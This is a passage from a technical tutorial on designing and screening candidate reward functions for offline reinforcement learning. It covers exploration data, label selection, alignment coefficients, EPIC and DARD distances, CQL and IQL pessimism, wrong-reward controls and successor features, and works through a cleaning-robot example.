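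Preparing for a fixed list of candidate rewards takes far fewer episodes than preparing for every possible reward. Chen and Zhang (2026) show in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that about H³SA·log M/ε² episodes are enough for M rewards known in advance. With 1,000 states and 40 candidates, log M is about 3.7, so this is roughly 270 times fewer episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithms. The advantage disappears only when the number of rewards grows exponentially with the number of states. Designers therefore need much less data if they write their candidates before collecting the log, but they lose the guarantee for any candidate they add later.

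These theorems apply to environments with finitely many states. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, the evidence comes from experiments. In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) collected data with agents that sought out situations their own models predicted badly. They relabeled the data for 14 simulated tasks, trained policies offline and measured the policies' performance. The table gives median scores, out of 1,000, from logs of five million steps. In the "sparse" version of the catching task, rewards are rarer and starting positions more limited.

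| Task | Best exploratory log | Random actions | Log from an agent trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 978 | 943 | 986 |
| Catch a ball in a cup (sparse) | 965 | 0 | 975 |
| Turn an object with a finger (hard) | 977 | 544 | 978 |
| Reach a target (hard) | 782 | 428 | 752 |
| Walk | 456 | 147 | 980 |

The exploratory logs were about as good as task-specific ones except on the four walking and standing tasks, where they did much worse. The "best" column uses the best of several exploration methods for each task, and a designer could not know in advance which method that would be. Across the exploratory logs, the size of the log predicted the final score considerably better than the amount of reward in it did.

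Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, ran nine exploration methods for a million steps each, relabeled the logs and trained policies with five algorithms. In one comparison, they trained a simulated two-legged walker offline to stand, walk, run and flip. Policies trained on an exploratory log scored on average 106% higher than those trained on a log from an agent that had learned only to stand. Training on a log with 25% exploratory data worked nearly as well on new tasks as training on a fully exploratory one, which is encouraging for designers who can't let a real robot explore freely.

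But more exploration can produce worse data. On a robot-arm task, purely random actions produced better data than any other method, because the exploring agents moved the arm to places far from the task. Both experiments also used rewards for clearly different tasks, whereas candidate rewards for the same task may differ only in rare situations, such as a full bin.

### Choosing which steps to label

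Code can easily relabel a million steps, but some rewards, often including the trusted measure, require a person's judgement or a laboratory test. The designer then has to decide which steps are worth labeling.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) labeled only some of the states in a log, replaced the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible reward, and trained a policy offline. The choice of replacement matters because, under candidate B, a zero would make an unlabeled step look perfectly clean. No simple rule for choosing states was best in every environment. In an environment with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labeling 30% of states at random gave an average return of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for choosing mostly the states that appeared most often in the log, which tended to miss the passage. In a cliff-walking task, random choice gave −1,275,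 far worse than the −93 from choosing states that the current policy visited. The best selections included states along good paths, states from which an agent could recover after a mistake, and penalty states such as traps.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling* keeps the labels and uses them to train the cautious reward model described above. Its method, SURE, gives each unlabeled step the score

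ρ(s,a) · σ² / (1 + σ²)

where σ is the model's uncertainty about that step and ρ is higher for steps that can lead to states the current policy values highly. It labels high-scoring steps, retrains and repeats. Across four simulated tasks, SURE reached 95% of the return available with full labels after labeling between 0.15% and 3.17% of states. In the largest maze it needed 0.15%, compared with 2.88% for random selection.

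SURE selects labels to help train one good policy, so it may leave the paths of other candidates' policies unlabeled. A designer comparing candidates needs the trusted measure along all of those paths, including the bad ones. The theory behind SURE allows any distribution of steps to replace ρ, so the designer could average the distributions of steps that the candidates' offline-trained policies are likely to visit. The experiments didn't test this, and it would work only for steps in the log, since labels can't add missing coverage.

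## Screening candidates before training any policy

Some candidates are bad enough to reject before any training. Relabeling the log gives every recorded episode a return under each candidate, so the designer can check whether a candidate ranks good episodes above bad ones. The designer can also measure how far a candidate is from a reward function already known to work.

### Ranking logged episodes

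Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which measures how well a candidate's ranking of episodes agrees with a person's:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of episodes that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the candidate, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a reversed order.

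The cleaning robot's four ten-step behaviours make six pairs. The trusted measure, used here in place of the person, ranks the two episodes that end with a clean floor above the two that leave one unit of dirt, with a tie within each group.

| Candidate | P | Q | X₀ | Y₀ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B both score 0, although B's best policy cleans the floor and A's leaves dirt on it. The coefficient weights a mistake about two mediocre episodes as heavily as one about the best episode, so a low value doesn't prove that training will fail. A more detailed ranking can separate A from B. If a person prefers finishing early to finishing late, and stopping one unit short to dumping, the values become −0.18 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.82 for C.

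The discount factor also affects agreement with the trusted measure. With γ = 0.9, C gives 1.90 to the robot that stops one unit short and only 1.30 to the one that finishes late. C's agreement drops from 1 to 0, even though the best policy under C is still to clean everything at once.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. They showed 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 episodes of the hunger-and-thirst game, then asked them to choose between pairs of reward functions. Participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. With the coefficient, their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96. The ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so these results don't include the work of ranking episodes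 by hand.

Coefficients computed from 12 episodes correlated highly with those computed from 1,200. But the researchers had deliberately collected varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards, and they warn that episodes with little variety can fail to reveal a faulty reward.

Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the episode returns. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the first group and 20% for the second. With standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was slow in both groups, which averaged 44 adjustments with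 the coefficient and 50 without. The researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. A designer who does this needs new comparisons for screening, because the model has already been fitted to the old ones.

### The Gran Turismo filter

Ma and colleagues used a simpler version of the coefficient, without ties, to choose which five of each round's ten reward functions to train. Because their recorded clips differed in length, they compared average reward per step instead of the return. The filter cut a four-round search from 40 training runs to 20, which saved about 40 days of machine time at about two days per run.

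However, the researchers concluded that the filter probably did little to pick the right five. They pooled 400 preferences from all ten searches and checked how often the coefficient predicted them. Each preference was a vision-language model's choice between two trained agents. The predictions were well above chance only when the coefficient used about 100 preferences. A single search started with none and added ten per round, so even in the fourth round the filter had only 30. Training agents on five randomly chosen rewards might have worked about as well. The searches never trained agents on the rejected rewards, so nobody knows how many good ones the filter discarded.

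Even 100 preferences may be too few, because in this test the preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the same pool as those used to check its predictions. That pool included clips of agents trained on the rewards being compared, which a real filter would not have because it runs before training. The labels were reasonably good, though. The vision-language model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 79%.

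### Checking that the expert comes out on top

A ranking isn't always available, but the designer may have one episode of expert behaviour. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, score a reward function by how often the expert beats other episodes:

S = ½ × (share of logged episodes with return ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with return < λ)

Here λ is the expert's return plus a tolerance of 1% of the return's absolute value. The noisy copies are 10,000 versions of the expert episode with small random errors added to the observations and actions. The last step stays unchanged because it often determines whether the episode counts as a success.

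Suppose the expert robot collects all three units and then waits. Under A, λ is 3.03, and the dumping episode's return of 8 exceeds it, so only two of the other three episodes pass. Under B and C, all three pass. Because this half of the score ignores the order of everything below the expert, it separates A from B, which the alignment coefficient couldn't do against the trusted measure. The other half is harder to interpret because it adds noise directly to the recorded numbers without simulating what the changed actions would have led to, so many noisy copies describe episodes that could never happen.

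In the experiments, a language model wrote five rewards and revised the best one after comparing it with the worst. The researchers relabeled the log with the highest-scoring reward and trained a policy offline. Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running, these policies scored a total of 724.8, compared with 692.4 for policies trained on the original rewards. The result is encouraging, but the researchers adjusted the scale of the rewards on a few tasks to improve performance and never trained agents online.

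More rounds of revision first improved the policies and then made them worse. Policies were best after one round for walking and running and after two for mazes. Old rewards stay in the pool, so the highest score never falls between rounds. Later rounds therefore found rewards that scored at least as well on the test but produced worse policies.

### Reward shaping and the EPIC distance

Comparing two reward functions step by step is difficult because potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that any other added term changes the best policy in at least some cases.

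Candidate C is a shaped version of the trusted measure. The trusted measure is zero until the last step, when it is minus the amount of dirt left on the floor. Let Φ be minus the amount of dirt on the floor, or zero once the episode has ended. With γ = 1, adding the shaping term to the trusted measure gives C, which is +1 for each unit collected and −1 for each unit dumped. The two rewards differ at almost every step, but they rank policies identically. Designers use shaping because it gives the agent feedback throughout the episode instead of only at the end.

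Shaping can still change the ranking of episodes that start in different states. Under C, a robot that collects four of five units scores 4 and a robot that collects three of three scores 3, although only the second leaves a clean floor. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks that never end, shaping is guaranteed to leave their coefficient unchanged only if both episodes in each pair come from the same distribution of starting states.

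Gleave and colleagues remove the shaping before they compare rewards. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward R to a standard form:

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently from the data, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. Suppose R is pure shaping, and let m be the average of Φ. The four terms are then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m). They sum to zero, so the shaping cancels out.

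EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the converted rewards differ only in scale and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The main experiment used a maze in which an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned reward functions in four ways, measured each function's distance from the true reward on data from random actions, and trained agents on each function. The table lists the agents' returns under the true reward.

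| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labeled steps | 0.036 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 |

### Impossible transitions and the DARD distance

EPIC draws S′ independently of s, so it needs the reward for moving between states that no single action connects. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a move that is impossible in the training environment may be possible where the agent is later used. However, this choice can cause trouble when the reward is a learned model. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The model's training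 data contains nothing like this, so its output is likely to be arbitrary.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict which states can come next:

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are usually close together.

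Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.165 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned from labeled steps. Agents trained on these rewards had returns of 32.8 and 82.3, respectively, so EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. In a second task, steering between bouncing balls, agents trained on the reward learned from labeled steps did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward, but that reward's EPIC distance was 0.690, compared with a DARD distance of 0.028.

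A model learned from data worked nearly as well as the true dynamics in most of these comparisons, but both environments were simple. DARD also works poorly when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, because the transitions it compares then all have almost the same reward and small errors in a learned reward can dominate the result.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) tested many such distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a distance of their own that also requires the value of a fixed policy in every state.

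Missing data are another problem when a reward is known only at logged steps, as with human grades. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, applied EPIC's conversion to one step of an eight-state example after adding random shaping, which the conversion should cancel out. The standard deviation of the result was 0 with every transition in the data, 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. They propose a distance that relies more on transitions likely to be in the data. A designer who has code for both rewards can avoid this problem by computing the missing values.

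### The need for a reference reward

All these distances are measured from a reference reward function that the designer already trusts at every step. Many designers don't have one, and a candidate can be far from the reference and still be good. In the Gran Turismo experiments, a reward's similarity to GT Sophy's expert-written reward correlated only weakly (−0.177) with the trained agent's finishing place, where a lower number is better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a similarly weak relationship.

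The maze results look much better because every learned reward there was an attempt to copy the reference, so a large distance meant the copy had failed. When people or language models write rewards independently, a large distance may mean only that the designs differ. Without a reference, a designer can still use the distances to find groups of near-duplicate candidates and train a policy on just one reward from each group.

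### What a pass shows

Suppose the robot's log doesn't contain the dumping episode. A ranks both clean floors above the dirty one in the remaining three episodes, so its alignment coefficient with the trusted measure rises from 0 to 1, the same as C's. B still scores 0. A designer who kept the top two candidates would reject B, whose best policy cleans the floor, and keep A, whose best policy is the exploit. PROF's comparison with logged episodes wouldn't help, because all three candidates would now pass it completely.

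EPIC has the same weakness, and Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to show it. Mirage equals the true maze reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The spot is across the wall from the agent and well away from the best path to the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random actions and 0.00005 on data from an expert, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, about as low as with the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only on data from a mixture of expert and random actions, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

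A candidate that passes these tests orders the recorded behaviour correctly. The tests can catch only exploits that are already in the log, and even a very small error on logged steps can allow a large loss after training. The designer can extend the log by scripting suspected exploits, such as having the robot empty its bin and collect the dirt again, or by adding episodes from agents partly trained on other rewards. A candidate like B can fail an ordering test and still train a good policy, so it is safer to reject only candidates that rank clearly bad episodes above the best ones.

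## Training a policy on the relabeled log

For each candidate reward that passes screening, offline RL has to learn a policy from the relabeled log alone. Q-learning can learn from steps that another policy took, but on a fixed log it tends to overrate actions that don't appear in the log. Pessimistic methods fix this, but the policy they produce may depend more on the log than on the reward.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails

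Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each logged step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

The reward r comes from the log, but the maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions the log never contains.

Suppose the designer has relabeled the cleaning robot's log with candidate C, and the log contains no bin-emptying. One unit of dirt is on the floor, two are in the bin, and two steps remain. In this example, the robot can only collect dirt or empty the bin. Emptying gives a reward of −2 and lets the robot collect one unit on the last step for a reward of 1, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. The neural network was not trained on this action but still outputs a value for it, say 5.

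| Action | In the log? | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Empty the bin | No | −1.1 | 5 |

The learned policy empties the bin. The error also spreads to earlier states. The step that led to this state gets a target of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 1.9, and the step before that gets 5.95 instead of 2.71. No logged step corrects the estimate for emptying the bin.

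These errors don't average out, because taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. They can also compound from one update to the next. Suppose a state leads back to itself, and the network always estimates the unlogged action's value at 20% above the logged action's. Each update then multiplies the logged action's estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 before adding the reward, so a positive estimate grows without limit.

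### How CQL and IQL add pessimism

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss for each logged state:

α · (log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, logged action))

The first term is close to the highest estimate in that state. Training therefore lowers the estimate for whichever action looks best and raises the estimate for the logged action. In the example, the penalty is α × (5.02 − 1), and 98% of the downward push applies to the estimate for emptying the bin. No logged reward counteracts this, so the estimate falls until collecting looks better. A larger α makes the method more pessimistic.

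Implicit Q-learning (IQL; Kostrikov et al., 2021) learns without estimating the value of any unlogged action. It replaces Q-learning's maximum over actions with a state value V(s), fitted only to logged actions. The fit weights squared errors by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V. If half the logged actions in a state have value 1 and half have value 0, then τ = 0.5 gives their average, 0.5, while τ = 0.9 gives 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action but can't exceed it. IQL then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 3, an action whose value is 1 above V gets about 20 times the weight of an action whose value equals V.

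Both methods treat good and bad rewards alike, so they also avoid an exploit that the log doesn't contain.

Pessimism can also be built into the reward. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) learn a reward from expert demonstrations and lower it for noisy copies of the expert's steps, so that agents stay close to the expert. A designer who altered a candidate reward in this way would no longer be scoring the original.

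### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the true reward with zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negative. They used five algorithms: CQL, IQL, two methods with proven pessimism guarantees (ATAC and PSPI), and the decision transformer, which predicts logged actions from a target return. They then ran the trained policies and scored them by the true reward.

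Many of the logs came from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline RL. The table gives ATAC's scores on a scale where random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, and the walker and half-cheetah have two. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" logs come from many policies saved during training.

| Log | Imitating the log | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
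|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper log, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward did. The true reward encourages the hopper to stay upright and move forward, so negating it penalizes both. Agents trained on the negated reward still stayed up for an average of 998 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the log.

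Li and colleagues explain this by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing return under the logged rewards while staying within the states and actions the log covers. They call the tendency to stay within the log a "survival instinct". When the reward is zero everywhere, all policies that stay within the log are equally good, so the constraint alone determines the result.

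Whether that result is good depends on the log. A hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing that happens afterwards, and the researchers also removed the falls from the logs with wrong rewards. A hopper can therefore remain in states the log covers only by staying upright. In the medium log, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Simple imitation doesn't have the same effect because it also copies the actions that lead to a fall, and agents that imitated the log stayed up for only 541 steps.

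How a designer records the end of an episode can create the same bias. Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and marked success as the end of an episode, which the algorithms treat as staying in the successful state forever. Failed attempts ran until the 500-step limit. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. They note that the original Meta-World data, without these endings, wouldn't generally have this bias.

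The cleaning robot's episodes all last ten steps, so episode length doesn't favour any behaviour. If someone switched the robot off whenever it dumped its bin on the floor, those episodes would be shorter, and a pessimistic method would tend to avoid dumping the bin on the floor under any reward, including candidate A.

### Where the reward makes a difference

Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate which behaviour is good. Policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better there than imitating the log. When the log mixed medium and expert behaviour, training on the true reward scored 91.5, and training on the wrong ones scored between 41 and 46. The reward also mattered more on the hopper and walker medium-replay logs, because they contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others.

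Li and colleagues warn that varied data can hurt when no good reward is available. This sensitivity to the reward helps a designer compare candidates, because if training on the log produced the same policy for every reward, the designer couldn't use the policies to tell good candidates from bad ones.

The researchers' scores for wrong rewards are probably somewhat inflated, because for every algorithm except the decision transformer, they tried up to four settings for each log and reward and kept the one with the highest true return. A designer working offline could not measure that return. Some scores were also unstable. PSPI averaged 101.1 on one hopper log with random rewards during tuning, but only 58.8 when the researchers repeated training with ten new seeds.

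Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that many benchmark logs barely need a reward. They trained policies on 17 D4RL logs with the true reward, with zero, and with the log's average reward at every step. To measure how much the true reward helped, they calculated

(true − best of the rest) / (true − worst of the rest)

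where each term is a policy's true return and "the rest" also includes a policy that acts at random. If the true reward did no better than the best of the rest, they set the result to zero. They considered a log suitable for testing learned rewards if the result was about 20% or more, and selected only five of the 17. The two maze logs scored 86% and 87%, because the agent in them had travelled to random places and only a reward could indicate the goal. All five hopper logs scored below 2%.

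They used advantage-weighted regression, an algorithm that imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those that did better than expected. When the reward is zero everywhere, no action does better than another, so all get equal weight and the algorithm just imitates the log. IQL uses the same weighting in its last step. Li and colleagues report that IQL scored 53.1 with zero reward on the medium hopper log, almost exactly the same as imitation.

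When a log contains varied behaviour, the choice of reward can determine what a policy trained on it learns to do. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random movement by a cart with a pole attached, then learned three rewards from people's comparisons of short clips. Offline training on this log produced a different behaviour for each reward. The policy that learned to balance the pole did so for 111 of 200 steps on average, compared with 23 in the log. Another policy spun the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the log.

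### Evidence from later studies

Later experiments with other methods mostly gave similar results. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of learning a reward from 60 comparisons between clips. The rewards differed markedly in how well they predicted new comparisons, but after IQL training on 12 D4RL logs the policies performed about equally well, which is worrying for a designer. Their average performance was close to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained policies with zero reward, to check how much training on each log depended on the reward.

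*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated diabetes treatment. The researchers reversed the reward labels on a growing share of the data, and performance dropped significantly only when every label was wrong. They suggest pessimism as the likely cause.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that zero labels affected IQL and CQL much more than they affected BPPO, another offline algorithm. The comparison uses rewards during training, which the researchers caution do not guarantee final performance.

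Some researchers test whether a log is suitable for comparing rewards before using it. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains policies with zero, random and negated rewards on every dataset, because a dataset on which these rewards work well is unsuitable for judging learned rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets on which agents can't learn the task with random or constant rewards.

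### Using wrong rewards as controls

A bad candidate reward can score well because the log, rather than the reward, determined the policy. If the cleaning robot always collected all the dirt and never emptied its bin during logging, training on the negative of A, which punishes collecting, may still produce a robot that leaves a clean floor. A good score for A on that log would therefore give the designer no information about A. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling with a different reward may not easily correct a bias in the log.

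In its theoretical analysis of SURE, the labeling method described earlier, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* splits the bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one into a term that depends on the data and a term that depends on the reward labels. Better labels reduce only the second term.

Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one. A designer can test candidate rewards the same way, by also training policies on zero, random and negated rewards and then estimating all the policies' values on the trusted measure. The trusted measure is the natural choice of reward to negate, since it is the same for all candidates. In this invented example, the score is the estimated percentage of the floor left clean.

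| Reward used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Candidate C | 92 |
| Candidate B | 84 |
| Candidate A | 79 |
| Zero | 81 |
| Random | 77 |
| Negated trusted measure | 71 |

The controls range from 71 to 81, a spread of 10 points, so the designer can take the 13-point gap between C and A seriously, but not the 8-point gap between C and B or the 5-point gap between B and A. Candidate A also scores below the zero reward, so there is no sign that the robot learned anything useful from it.

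The ATAC results show that the spread is a rough threshold. On the medium hopper log, the three controls score within 2.5 points of one another, yet the true reward scores almost 7 points below the lowest. A difference larger than the spread can therefore be misleading, so a candidate should also beat the best control. On the hopper's medium-replay log, the negated reward scored so low that the spread is 29 points. The true reward beat the best control by 24 points, but the rule would dismiss this substantial improvement because it is smaller than the spread. In such a case, the designer can get a less strict threshold by leaving out the negated reward and training on several sets of random rewards.

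Training one policy on the trusted measure itself also helps. If this policy does no better than the one trained on zero reward, the log probably can't separate the candidates. The measure may instead be hard to learn from, for instance because it gives no feedback until the last step.

The controls must differ from the candidates only in the reward. On the medium walker log, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but Li and colleagues had also removed the final steps of falls from the zero-reward log. When they removed those steps and kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1, so the missing steps alone can explain the drop.

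Reward scale matters for a similar reason. Under IQL, doubling a candidate reward doubles Q − V, which has the same effect on the policy's weights as doubling β. The policy then departs further from the log, although the candidate's best policy hasn't changed. Putting all candidates on a common scale before offline training removes this difference. The designer should also fix the pessimism settings in advance and repeat the comparison with a stronger and a weaker setting, because a ranking that changes with α or β depends on the algorithm as well as the rewards.

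### Measuring the bias of a log

Li and colleagues combine the controls into one number that estimates how strongly the log favours good behaviour:

bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

J* estimates the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of the three control policies. The denominator is how far the worst control falls below J*. With 100 as the best score, the bias computed from the ATAC results is about 12 for the medium hopper log and 1.7 for the half-cheetah log that mixes medium and expert data. For the expert walker log, every control scores above 100, so the denominator is zero and the bias is infinite. A high bias means that even a wrong reward produces a good policy, so the log is poorly suited to comparing candidates.

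The formula needs a measure with a sensible zero. If the cleaning robot's trusted measure is minus the amount of dirt left on the floor, the best possible value is zero, and so is the numerator. Using the percentage of floor left clean avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues measured the true returns by running each policy for 50 episodes. A designer who can't run policies has to replace J_zero, J_random and J_negated with OPE estimates, and J* with a known maximum or another estimate. The ratio magnifies errors in these estimates when the control scores are high. If the hopper's lowest control score, 91.5, could be wrong by 5 points in either direction, the hopper's bias could be from 7 to 29. The separate estimates, with their uncertainty, are more useful than the ratio.

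### Training once for many rewards

Training a separate offline policy for each candidate is slow when there are many candidates. Most of Li and colleagues' runs took about five and a half hours each on a cloud machine. At that rate, forty candidates and three controls, with five seeds each, would take almost 1,200 hours. Some methods avoid the repeated training by learning from the log once, without any reward, and then producing a policy for whatever reward the designer supplies.

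The idea goes back to the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy, it records the expected number of future visits to each state and action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these numbers by the rewards and summing gives the policy's value, so evaluating that policy under a new reward requires no new training.

Large environments have too many states to count each one separately. *Successor features* are instead the expected totals of a few chosen quantities. Three quantities are enough for the cleaning robot, and their totals are shown here without discounting.

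| Behaviour | Units collected | Units dumped | Units on the floor, added over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all three units, then wait | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collect and dump repeatedly | 8 | 6 | 15 |

These totals give each behaviour's return under all three candidates. The return under A is the first total, the return under B is minus the third, and the return under C is the first minus the second. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that this works for any reward that is a weighted sum of the chosen features. A penalty for collisions would need a feature that records them.

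To get a new policy, the designer can use *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, this method calculates every action's value under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest of these values. The new policy can improve on all the stored ones, but it may miss a good behaviour that none of them approximates.

*Forward-backward representations* (FB), which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features as well. A backward network B turns each state and action into a vector, and a forward network F predicts the future visits of a whole family of policies, each identified by a vector z. For a new reward, the designer computes

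z = average over logged steps of r(s,a) · B(s,a)

and the policy takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, describe FB as approximately solving any problem with additive rewards, given sufficient capacity. Their own version also handles objectives that aren't sums of rewards, such as visiting a chosen mixture of states, but it has to search for the policy.

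Training takes a manageable amount of data for a simulated robot. *SUAF* (2026) reports that One-Step FB, a recent variant, trains on five million logged steps for a simulated walker and cheetah, or one million for a maze and a cube task, then uses 100,000 steps with rewards to find the policy for each new task. The walker and cheetah logs come from an exploration method, and *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) also trains on exploratory data for some of its tasks. Performance on such data may be a poor guide to performance on the log of a robot that has always done the same job.

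*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that, when the log is narrow, methods of this kind can generalise poorly if their policies choose actions outside it. To compare such methods on D4RL data, the paper adds a term that keeps policies close to the logged behaviour. This term reintroduces pessimism, so controls are needed again.

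*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) identifies the choice of practice tasks as another weakness. These methods usually train on task vectors drawn uniformly at random, many of which may not correspond to anything the agent can achieve. Drawing the vectors from the log instead raised performance on new tasks by an average of 20%, but this may make the method less suited to a candidate reward function whose best behaviour differs greatly from the logged behaviour.

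Calculating z can also introduce error. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) trains FB on a ring-shaped area that the log covers unevenly. Because z is an average over logged steps, the densely covered parts dominate it, and the resulting policy can be poor. The paper proposes choosing z to match the states that the policy itself would visit.

This error would especially affect candidates A and C, which differ only on steps where the robot dumps dirt. If the log contains five such steps in 10,000, the two candidates will have almost the same z, and FB will return nearly the same policy for both, unless the network has learned very large vectors for those steps.

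These methods are therefore better suited to sorting a large set of candidates than to making the final choice. The designer can use them to group candidates that lead to similar policies, then run CQL or IQL on a few from each group, along with the controls. Random and negated rewards also work as controls for FB, but a zero reward doesn't, because it makes z zero and gives every action the same value.

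## Estimating a policy's value by importance sampling

The next step is to estimate how each offline-trained policy, including the controls, would score on the trusted measure. Importance sampling (IS) averages the results of logged episodes, giving more weight to those the new policy is more likely to produce than the logging policy was. It needs no model of the environment, but its estimates become unreliable when episodes are long or the two policies differ greatly.

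### From episode probabilities to weights

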